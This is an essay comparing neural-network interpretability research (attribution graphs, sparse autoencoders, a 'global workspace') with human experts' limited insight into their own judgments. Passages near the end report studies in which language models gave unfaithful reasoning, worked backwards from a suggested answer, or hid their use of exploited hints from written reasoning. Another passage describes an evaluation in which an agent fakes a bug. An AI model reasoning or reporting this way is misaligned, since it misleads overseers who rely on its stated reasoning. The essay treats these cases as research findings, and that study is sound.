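The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and still left a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for a smaller research model with 18 layers. Without corrections specific to each prompt, the smaller model's replacement chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, though the researchers had left out the easiest ones. With the corrections, the outputs match exactly, but only because the researchers put the missing part back without explaining it, so the match is no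 evidence that the graph is right.

Attribution graphs sometimes omit the part of the mechanism that matters. Ameisen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku choose the year World War II ended from three options, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that responds to whatever follows "(b)". It doesn't show how the model picked out 1945, because attention made that selection and the method doesn't explain attention. In another case, the model refused a request for malicious software written in scrambled spelling. Nearly everything in the graph for the scrambled words was unexplained error, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

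The graphs also leave out inactive features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. If the model invents a fact about somebody, this may be because the features for declining were inactive, which a standard graph would not show.

### From one graph to the general mechanism

Even a perfect attribution graph would be a local explanation, because its attention patterns, errors and active features are all specific to one prompt. The researchers had to build another graph to find out how the model names the capital of the state containing Oakland, though the new graph turned out to be similar. People can therefore sometimes explain an answer from Claude 3.5 Haiku without knowing the general mechanism, whereas they know the voting machine's whole mechanism but struggle to say which votes were responsible.

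The transcoder has some weights between features that stay the same for every prompt, and these might describe the general mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues found most of them hard to understand. Millions of features act on the same activations, so even features that are never active together have weights between them, and these weights usually don't affect what the model does. The researchers can filter them out by keeping only the weights between features that are active on the same texts. But if one feature always prevents another from activating, the two never appear together, so the filter removes a connection that matters.

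A larger transcoder doesn't solve this. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed twelve prompts with the word "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders leave less of the computation unexplained, but their features are more specific, so the description gets longer as it gets more accurate.

### Arithmetic by many small rules

Arithmetic is a good test because it can be done with a short mechanism, which children learn at school. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for such a mechanism in four language models with no special training in arithmetic, and found a large collection of rough rules instead.

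Researchers gave a model a problem such as "226 − 68 =", replaced one component's activations with those from an unrelated problem such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. They found a circuit in which a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position, and later MLP layers produce the answer. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activation, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by its score for the right answer. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough.

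Each of these neurons tends to follow a simple rule. One, for example, raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180 when the answer to a subtraction lies in that range. In a simplified version, three such rules together solve 226 − 68, though none would be enough alone. The 150-to-180 rule leaves 31 candidates, a rule for answers ending in 8 narrows them to 158, 168 and 178, and a rule for answers between 140 and 165 leaves only 158.

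The researchers classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation as following rules of this kind. Their test was fairly loose, requiring only about 60% overlap between the problems that activated a neuron and those that fitted the rule. They also looked only at problems the models got right. Still, the result makes it unlikely that these models use anything like the school method. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were not important for the others, so understanding how a model adds would only partly explain how it subtracts.

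In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues found similar but more orderly rules in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, one path uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that the answer ends in 5, another estimates that the sum is around 92, and together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had combined the rough size with the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same pattern, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The two-path account is therefore useful but doesn't predict every result.

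Kantamneni and Tegmark found that language models represent numbers partly by size and partly by remainders, much like the clock in the small addition network. Keeping only these parts of the activations preserved much of the models' performance. But some important features, such as those for sums that begin with certain digits, don't fit this pattern. So a short description can explain approximately how these models add, but an exact one would have to include a great many particular rules. Someone who wants to know why a model got one sum wrong may need those rules.

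### Different features from different starts

If a model has a definite list of features, two sparse autoencoders trained on it should find mostly the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two on the same layer of a small language model, Pythia 160M, with the same data in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. Each autoencoder had 32,768 features. They paired features from one with features from the other to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a pair as shared if its similarity was at least 0.7, where 1 means identical.

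The two autoencoders shared only 42% of their features. For a larger model, Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with about 131,000 features shared 30%. Many of the unshared features made sense. For instance, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had no real counterpart in the other autoencoder.

A rough check using Paulo and Belrose's results suggests that autoencoders don't each find a random part of one true list that is too long for any of them to hold. Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia. If each one had found a random 42% of a common list, a feature in one would have a 58% chance of being absent from any other, and about a 1% chance (0.58<sup>8</sup>) of being absent from all eight others. In fact, about 35% were absent from all eight.

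Random selection from one list therefore can't explain this, although a list with many rare features might. The most frequently active features tended to appear in all nine autoencoders and the rarest in only one, which fits Lillicrap and Kording's view that what a network knows has a heavy tail. However, larger autoencoders agreed with each other less, which would be surprising if they were all approaching the same complete list.

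The amount of disagreement also depends on the kind of autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose mostly used autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the strongest features, but found more agreement among autoencoders trained with the older penalty on feature strengths. Earlier studies with smaller autoencoders of the older kind found over 90% agreement on the language model GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a list of features is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but that we shouldn't take it as the list the model truly uses. This seems right, and it undermines any proof of safety that depends on having listed every feature the model uses.

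### Several circuits for one network

Circuits have the same problem. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on simple logical functions, so that they could search each network exhaustively for explanations. They found that several circuits could reproduce one network's behaviour, that one circuit could have several interpretations, and that several different algorithms could pass the same causal tests.

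A hypothetical network shows how this can happen. It fires only when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is on. Its four units detect "A without B", "B without A", "A or B" and "A and B". The network adds the first three, subtracts the fourth, and fires if the total exceeds 0.5. The total is 2 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. If one researcher removes the last two units, the network still works, because the total is then 1 or 0. The same is true if another researcher removes the first two instead. Each could claim to have found the circuit, but they would describe different algorithms.

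In this case, a better explanation is that the network uses both methods. But checking this requires an account of every unit, which nobody has for a large model. An explanation that passes a causal test on a language model may therefore describe only one of several methods the model uses at once.

These results show that a short explanation can work without being the only one that does. They are not evidence that mechanisms are long, since the competing explanations of a tiny network may all be short. How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer can use either of two explanations if they predict the same effects for every change she might make.

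### Training models to be readable

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid superposition instead of undoing it. In November 2025 they described language models they had trained on computer code while forcing most weights to be zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for a feature to spread across many neurons.

Researchers found the circuit for a task by removing as much of the model as they could without ruining its performance on that task. One task was to close quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. An attention head then copies the kind of mark to the end of the text. This mechanism is easy to follow, and it explains each decision it produces.

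This shows that a model can learn to predict text partly through short mechanisms. It doesn't show that ordinary models use them, because OpenAI's researchers built theirs to have few connections, much as Rudin recommends building readable models from the start. Sparser weights also made the models less capable. Larger models offered a better balance between sparsity and capability, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a tiny number by current standards. They also reported early attempts to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. If that works at scale, it would be much stronger evidence that ordinary models use short mechanisms.

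Matching quotation marks also has a simple rule. Forcing weights to zero can't create a rule where none exists, as with the facts about balloons that Lillicrap and Kording had in mind.

### A small shared workspace

The best recent evidence for a compact structure in large models comes from Anthropic. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) reports that several Claude models do much of their multi-step reasoning through a small set of internal patterns, each linked to a word.

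They found these patterns with a tool called the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the words the model goes on to produce, at that point in the text or later. If *h* is the activations at that layer, the scores for all possible tokens are, apart from some rescaling,

scores = *W* *J* *h*

Here *J* is the effect of small changes in *h* on the activations at the last layer, averaged over a thousand prompts, and *W* is the weights the model uses to turn its last activations into scores. Averaging matters because an activation might lead to a certain word in one prompt for reasons specific to that prompt.

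For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

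About 25 of these word patterns are active at a time, and they never account for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. To check whether they matter more than the rest, the researchers found each unspoken concept by a separate method and divided its representation into a part made of word patterns and a remainder. They then swapped each part on 90 two-step questions.

| What the researchers swapped | Share of answers that changed as predicted |
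|---|---|
| The part made of word patterns | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, while holding the word patterns fixed | 6% |

So the smaller part produces most of the effect, and the remainder acts mostly by changing the word patterns. Different operations can also use the same pattern. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But the swap worked less reliably across other subjects, succeeding in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength.

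Anthropic says in its summary that the workspace isn't involved in most of what a language model does. The researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Suppressing the strongest word patterns brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero, but barely affected judgements about whether a text was positive or negative.

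The finding partly supports the idea of a compact mechanism. The workspace holds intermediate results of the model's computation, so reading "spider" there helps explain the answer 8. It doesn't explain how the model got from webs to spiders or from spiders to 8, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know what causes a concept to enter the workspace. The lens also shows only concepts with one-token names, doesn't show how they are related, and sometimes gives words that nobody can make sense of. Most of the evidence comes from the company that built the models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

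### What researchers now aim for

The mixed results led some researchers to change their aims. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had done badly on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in what users write. A linear probe, which learns a weighted sum of the model's activations from labelled examples, did better, including on kinds of text that weren't in its training data. The team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

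In December 2025 the team went further and argued for what it called pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers choose a concrete problem, measure progress on it, and use the simplest method that works, even if it reveals little about the mechanism. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had also led the work that decoded the small addition network, so he knew that at least some mechanisms can be understood.

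Gao replied the same month, defending the ambitious aim of fully understanding networks. He argued that researchers were finding steadily simpler and more faithful circuits, citing OpenAI's sparse models as an example. The two sides disagree more about what to do with the evidence than about the evidence itself. Researchers who seek full mechanisms accept that they don't have one for any large model, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that most current work addresses only parts of that goal. The pragmatists still study the insides of models. In May 2025 Anthropic released its graph software in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), and Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, describes a joint project in which Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other groups reproduced and extended the graphs.

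The workspace research shows that partial knowledge of a model can be enough to predict how training will work. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then tested it, without interrupting, on 27 cases in which an AI agent had faked a software bug and had to report on its work. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 means presenting the fake as real. When the researchers suppressed 176 word patterns related to ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22. They had predicted that the training would work this way.

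Partial knowledge is much weaker support for a claim that a model will never do something. Researchers need only one circuit to show that a model uses a hospital's identity to diagnose pneumonia, but to show that it never does, they would have to rule out every other way that information could affect the answer. Gurnee and colleagues recognise this limit in their own method, recommending the lens for spotting signs of deception but warning that training could make a harmful behaviour so automatic that it no longer passes through the workspace.

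## What human pattern recognition shows

A professional chick sexer can tell the sex of a chick a few hours old after looking at it for half a second. Horsey reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that sexers often say they have no idea how they do this, which has interested philosophers as a case of knowledge without justification. One sexer remembered a colleague telling him, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel". If human experts have the same gap between skill and explanation as neural networks, the networks' opacity may not be unusual.

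A fair comparison between human experts and models has to distinguish an expert's accuracy, her explanation of how she decides, and what an outside investigator can find out about how she decides. An expert may be unable to describe a rule she uses, even if an investigator could discover it quickly. She may also give a fluent explanation that an experiment shows to be false.

### Sorting chicks

Egg producers want to remove male chicks before paying to feed them, but visible differences between the sexes appear only about a month after hatching. In the late 1920s, people in Japan found a way to tell the sex of newly hatched chicks. The sexer gently squeezes open the chick's vent and looks at the "bead", a bump the size of a pinhead. Professionals sort about 1,000 chicks an hour and are right more than 98% of the time.

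*Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) investigated what the sexers see. Biederman had occasionally studied a published set of 18 pictures over almost two decades without finding any difference between the males and the females. The researchers therefore interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important part of each picture. In the circled areas, they saw that the bead was convex in males and flat or concave in females. They showed Carlson a sketch of this, and he agreed.

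They then wrote instructions that took about a minute to read. The instructions explained where to find the bead and said that males look round, like a ball or a watermelon, while females look pointed or flat. The researchers asked 36 students and academics with no experience to judge the 18 pictures, knowing that half were male. About half of these novices then read the instructions, and everyone judged the same pictures again in a different order. Nobody learned which of their answers were right. Five professionals also judged the pictures.

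| Who judged the pictures | Average over the 18 pictures | Weighted by how common each type of chick is |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

Practice alone doesn't explain the improvement, because novices who got no instructions fell from 59.0% to 54.1% on their second attempt. The instructions also changed which pictures people got wrong. Before the instructions, novices and professionals found different pictures difficult, and the correlation between the two groups' scores on each picture was only .21. Afterwards it was .82.

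The novices had not become better at sexing chicks than the professionals. The pictures came from 1940 and 1941 articles meant to show rare and difficult types, and none of the professionals had ever seen such pictures. With a live chick, professionals can vary the pressure and watch the bead change shape. In one picture, a female's concave bead looked convex, and all five professionals called the chick male. Biederman and Shiffrar also say that their novices could hardly have matched professionals on the job, which requires skilled handling of the birds.

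Another weakness of the study is that the researchers worked out their rule from the same 18 pictures they used to test it, which is like measuring a model's accuracy on its training data. The rule might do worse on new pictures, although such a simple rule is unlikely to fit these 18 by chance. The similar mistakes are good evidence that the professionals also rely on the shape of the bead, but they don't prove it, because a misleading photograph could fool people who use different methods.

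Chick sexers can describe part of their method, contrary to the legend that they can say nothing about it. They said they looked at the bead, and some described males as "round" and females as "pointy", which is most of what the researchers found. But they also said they matched each chick to one of many "types". One knew 45 types for each sex, and another had heard there were over 1,000. None remembered seeing a simple diagram during training. They had learned by sexing live birds while experts checked the results.

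A skill can combine a short rule with a long list of exceptions. The professionals estimated that they took 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy, but 3.3 years to reach their best, which averaged 99.4%. They had a financial reason to learn the rare types. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct chick and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so someone with 97% accuracy would have lost money. Biederman and Shiffrar think that professionals recognise rare types by comparing them with remembered examples. If so, one sentence describes most of what they know, but the rest takes years to learn. Lillicrap and Kording describe the rules of good play in Go in a similar way.

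Horsey argues that experts rely on separate cues even when they seem to see a whole at once. His best evidence comes from reading. Most people feel that they recognise whole words at a glance, but when researchers asked whether a word named a flower, people often wrongly accepted "rows", which sounds like "rose". They must have converted the letters into sounds without noticing. This is an argument by analogy, and it doesn't identify the cues that any particular expert uses. Still, some experts' mistakes suggest that they use such cues. Bird-watchers identify distant birds by their "jizz", or overall look. A crowd of them once gathered to see a wading bird whose jizz nobody recognised because it had lost its tail. They could tell that it was a very common species only when it came closer.

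### Reasons for choices people did not make

The sexers' accounts were incomplete but roughly right. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. On this view, people explain their judgments using general theories about what usually causes what, so their explanations are right when the real cause is also a plausible one.

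In one study, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the one furthest to the right over the one furthest to the left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when interviewers asked about it directly.

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Memorising that pair made them more likely to say "Tide". Over eight such tests, the pairs raised the rate of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. The students could remember the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason, saying instead that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mother used it. Some of these reasons may have been correct. At those rates, about half of the students who gave the expected answer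 would have given it anyway, and the experiment can't show which students those were.

People also mentioned causes that had no effect. In one experiment, 152 students read a scene from a John Updike novel in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of those who read the description said it increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect, which suggests both groups relied on a shared theory about fiction. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people are wrong in general.

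Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch people giving false reasons for their choices. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps immediately, and no more than 26% even when counting those they later said they had noticed.

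People explained choices they hadn't made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the ones they had made. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when their real choice was blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted their real choice, such as a smile, when the woman in the photograph they were now holding looked solemn. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, found the same effect when they secretly swapped jams and teas after people had chosen between them. People detected no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even with tastes as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit.

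The card trick resembles the test in which Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights and found that some saliency maps hardly changed. In both cases researchers broke the connection between a decision and its explanation, which still looked as convincing as before. But the trick doesn't show that people's reasons for their real choices are false. Someone who finds a photograph in her hand has good reason to think she chose it, and may sensibly describe what she likes about it.

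### How much people know about their choices

In their 2014 review, *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks concluded that psychologists had greatly exaggerated how much of decision-making is unconscious. They argue that to test awareness fairly, experimenters must ask people about the information that actually produced their decision, and do so soon afterwards. In their view, many famous experiments did not meet these conditions.

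The stocking study is one of them. People usually examined the stockings from left to right. If they preferred each new pair whenever it seemed no worse than the last, they would always end up choosing the rightmost of four identical pairs. These shoppers would be right to say that they had compared quality and to deny that they had preferred a position. Newell and Shanks compare them to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. Nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that the study is about the causes of a decision process, whereas introspection is about the process itself.

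This is a good defence of what the shoppers said about their method, but it doesn't show that they could reliably say what would have changed their choice. They would probably have chosen another pair if someone had moved the chosen one to the left, yet almost all of them denied this. An applicant refused a loan usually wants to know what would have changed the decision. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that a study of unconscious influences is only as good as its measure of awareness, but they think Newell and Shanks understate the evidence. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014), in *Why decision making may not require awareness*, also disagree with the review.

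Studies of experts give mixed results. In 1972 Paul Slovic and colleagues compared the importance 13 stockbrokers said they gave various facts with the importance their choices implied, and found a correlation of only .34. However, it is hard to put numbers on one's own judgment, and people may do better if they only have to recognise it. Clare Harries and colleagues tested this with family doctors in 2000. The doctors decided whether to prescribe drugs for 130 imaginary patients, each described by 13 facts. Ten months later, each doctor saw 12 bar charts, one of which showed how much each fact had influenced her decisions, and picked the three that seemed closest to her own. Doctors included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so they knew something about their own methods but often didn't recognise them.

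*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that people know how they choose. Participants made 100 choices, each between two rental homes that differed in nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers worked out the real weights by fitting models to the choices. The average correlation between reported and real weights was .80 and .86 in two such studies, and .57 in a third study, about films. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, and their average prediction was .44.

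To test whether participants had inferred the weights from their own choices, the researchers showed all the choices to other people and paid them to work out the weights. These observers did clearly worse, so the participants probably had some direct access to their own thinking. The participants were less good at reporting how they had combined the weights. Between 35% and 47% described their method fully correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

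These results are compatible with the experiments on faces and detergents. Each home in the study was presented as a list of nine named facts, and the researchers had told participants to pay attention to how they chose. A face doesn't come with such a list, and people can think of Tide without making any obvious comparison. People seem to explain their judgments better when the information already has names, just as readable models are easier to build for tables of loan data than for photographs.

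### Half-second judgments of mammograms

Radiologists can often tell at a glance that a mammogram is abnormal before they have found a lump. In *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) gave 23 radiologists brief glimpses of mammograms. Some came from women who had been told their results were normal but whose next screening found cancer. Some of these earlier images contained no visible sign of cancer, but the radiologists could still detect that something was abnormal.

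*Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021) again found that radiologists did slightly better than chance in half-second tests. Unlimited viewing time made no consistent difference, so the radiologists weren't simply failing to name a cue that they would have found with more time.

A first impression is also hard to explain if it changes from one occasion to the next. *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* tested 39 radiologists twice on the same images, for half a second each time. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.75 counts as good, none of the radiologists reached 0.75 for agreement with themselves, and only 13 reached 0.6. Agreement between different radiologists was 0.31. If a radiologist flags a woman's mammogram on Monday and passes it on Friday, the image can't fully explain either decision.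 A network normally gives the same output when it reads the same image twice, so there is a fixed decision to explain.

Even so, first impressions contain useful information, and outsiders can study where it comes from. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence* reports that first impressions add to what people or machines find on detailed inspection. The study used cases that one of two earlier readers had missed. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression* reports that measurements of a whole image can predict radiologists' first impressions of it. We may learn more about a first impression from such measurements than from the radiologist, though predicting the impression doesn't prove that the measurements caused it.

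People can learn this skill in much the same way as a network does. In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023) gave 15 untrained people nine practice sessions. After each image, the researchers told participants only its category. Twelve participants improved on every kind of image, including those with no visible lesion. The researchers knew the images, labels and schedule, but couldn't tell from these what the participants had learned to see.

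### A code for faces

Most people can recognise a friend's face but can't explain how. In 2017 the neuroscientists Le Chang and Doris Tsao found a short description of how neurons in the brains of macaque monkeys represent faces. They described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as skin tone. They showed monkeys 2,000 computer-generated faces while recording from 205 neurons in areas that respond to faces.

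Chang and Tsao found that each cell's firing rate was roughly a weighted sum of those numbers. In a simplified version with two numbers, a cell might respond to 0.6 times the width of a face plus 0.8 times its darkness, both measured from the average face. A face with width 1 and darkness 0 gives 0.6, and so does a face with width 0.2 and darkness 0.6. This cell responds equally to the two faces, but a cell with different weights can respond differently to each. Chang and Tsao could use the responses of all the cells together to reconstruct the face a monkey was looking at.

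They confirmed this by designing faces that looked very different but should have the same effect on a given cell, and the cell responded to them in nearly the same way. This counts against the older idea that each cell stands for a particular person. The test also used the explanation to predict something nobody had yet observed, which is the kind of test Olah and colleagues recommend for circuits.

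Lillicrap and Kording doubt that we can describe compactly what a brain has learned, and this is a compact description of part of it. But it covers only how the cells represent faces, not how the brain gets from light on the retina to those 50 numbers or how a monkey decides whether it knows a face. The researchers also chose the 50 numbers, so they could find only a code that those numbers can express. Still, they learned something that neither a monkey nor a person could have told them.

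### What models say about their own reasoning

Language models can also describe how they reached an answer, and researchers can compare that description with the model's internal computation. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. But it had computed the sum's rough size and last digit separately.

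The model's training text contains many explanations of carrying and probably none of the method the model uses, so it isn't surprising that it gave the usual explanation. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people also use common theories to explain themselves. The model's explanation misdescribed its own mechanism, but the arithmetic was correct, so anyone could safely use the explanation to learn to add.

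Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text may be more faithful than an explanation given afterwards, because the model uses what it has written to produce the next words, but it can still mislead. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and round down, and added that they had got 4. The model couldn't calculate the cosine, but it wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives exactly 4. The attribution graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the suggested answer.

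In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on a larger scale. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and a faithful account of its reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accounts mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. The experiment is much like the study of word pairs and detergents, but has the advantage that a model can answer the same question again with no memory of the first attempt, which a student who has memorised "ocean" and "moon" can't do.

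The researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to use the hints on more than 99% of questions, but in most of the settings they mentioned the hints in their written reasoning less than 2% of the time. Someone relying on that reasoning would have missed nearly all of what training had taught the models.

Other tests were less discouraging. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one thing is larger than another and whether it is smaller, and counted how often a model argued for the same answer to both. Their 2025 results ranged from 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering. The same model can therefore look very faithful in this test and unfaithful in another. This test detects only contradictions, and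 a model can follow a hint without mentioning it or contradicting itself. In the same year, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that it is harder for models to hide what they are doing when a task is too difficult to do without writing out the steps. So written reasoning is better evidence about the steps a model needed than about everything that influenced it. All of these models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

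Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris and colleagues tested whether models can report how they weigh the properties of different options, much as Morris's study of home rentals did with people. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between options such as flats and holidays according to randomly generated weights. The training contained only the choices, but the models could report the weights fairly accurately. Training them to give such reports made the reports more accurate, even about choices the researchers hadn't trained the models to make. As in the study of people, the options were lists of named properties, which is probably the easiest case.

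In October 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic described a different test, in which he added the activation pattern for a concept to a model while asking whether it noticed an unusual thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported one when Lindsey had added nothing. Since the conversation contained no clue, this is some evidence that the model can access its own internal state, but the access is unreliable.

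Lindsey also ran an experiment that resembles the card trick with faces. He inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. When he also added the concept of bread to the model's earlier activations, it more often accepted the word as its own and gave a reason for it. It was then explaining a choice it hadn't made, like the people holding the wrong photograph. But its answer also depended on its earlier activations, so it wasn't only inventing a reason to fit the text.

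The workspace that Gurnee and colleagues described may help explain why models report some things and not others. If a model's reports depend on this workspace, they should be best about intermediate results, such as "spider", and worst about automatic processing, such as writing fluent Spanish. This is still a conjecture, and the experiments on addition and hints don't test it directly.

### Sex from a photograph of the retina

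In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a neural network trained on photographs from 284,335 patients could predict a person's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye. It scored 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Eye doctors had not known to look for such a difference, and the network's predictions did not show them what it was.

The researchers mapped the parts of the photographs that most affected the answer. The maps highlighted the blood vessels, the macula (the centre of vision) and the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, along with weaker signals across the whole retina. Like Carlson's circles on the pictures of chicks, they marked the relevant areas but didn't show which features in those areas mattered.

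In 2023, Parsa Delavari and colleagues trained their own network to recognise sex, studied similar maps, and listed 14 possible differences between male and female eyes. Nine of the 14 held up in a separate set of photographs, and five of those nine held up in another set. Male eyes had longer blood vessels with more branches and branching points, and the vessels covered more of one part of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker in male eyes.

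They then taught these signs to 26 ophthalmologists. Before training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance, or than 31 people with no expertise. After training, their performance improved by 2.63 standard deviations. As with the chicks, people learned to see a visible difference they had missed, but this time they learned it from a network.

Delavari and colleagues tested their 14 guesses and found that nine were wrong or too weak to confirm. Someone who had trusted the maps alone would have believed all 14. The five confirmed differences describe eyes, but they don't establish how the network decides. It might rely on different signs that tend to occur with longer vessels. To find out, researchers would have to change the vessels in a photograph and see whether the network's answer changes, or trace the computation inside the network.

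### What investigators can open

The double-standard argument is right that human experts and networks can both learn from labelled examples to detect patterns that nobody has put into words. It is also right that an investigator can sometimes find a short rule behind such a skill, and that a fluent explanation can be false in either case. But the chick sexers' skill was less mysterious than its reputation suggested. Nobody had drawn the diagram, and once two psychologists asked the right questions, a beginner could learn the basic rule in a minute.

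Investigators can examine a neural network more directly than a human brain. Chang and Tsao recorded from 205 cells in brains that contain billions, and they could not read the connections between those cells. Researchers studying InceptionV1 could read every weight that led into its curve detectors. Engineers can also copy a network, remove one part, test it on a million images and put the part back. Investigators studying a human expert mostly have to rely on her answers, her mistakes and her own account of how she decides, and each test may affect how she does on the next.

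This access doesn't guarantee understanding. All of the retinal network's weights were available, and still nobody learned from them to look at the length of the blood vessels. But an expert can help an investigator in ways that a network usually can't. Carlson could point to the bead, look at a sketch and say whether it was right, and "round" meant the same to him as it did to the novices. A language model can also answer questions about itself, but its answers need to be checked against its internals.

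Access to a system's internals helps most when someone suspects that a decision is based on the wrong thing. Suppose a hospital worries that its radiologists are more likely to diagnose cancer just because an X-ray came from a clinic with many sick patients. It could hide the clinic's name, but it couldn't make a radiologist forget what that clinic's images look like. With a network, engineers could search for internal signals that identify the clinic, suppress them, and rerun every scan to see which diagnoses change.
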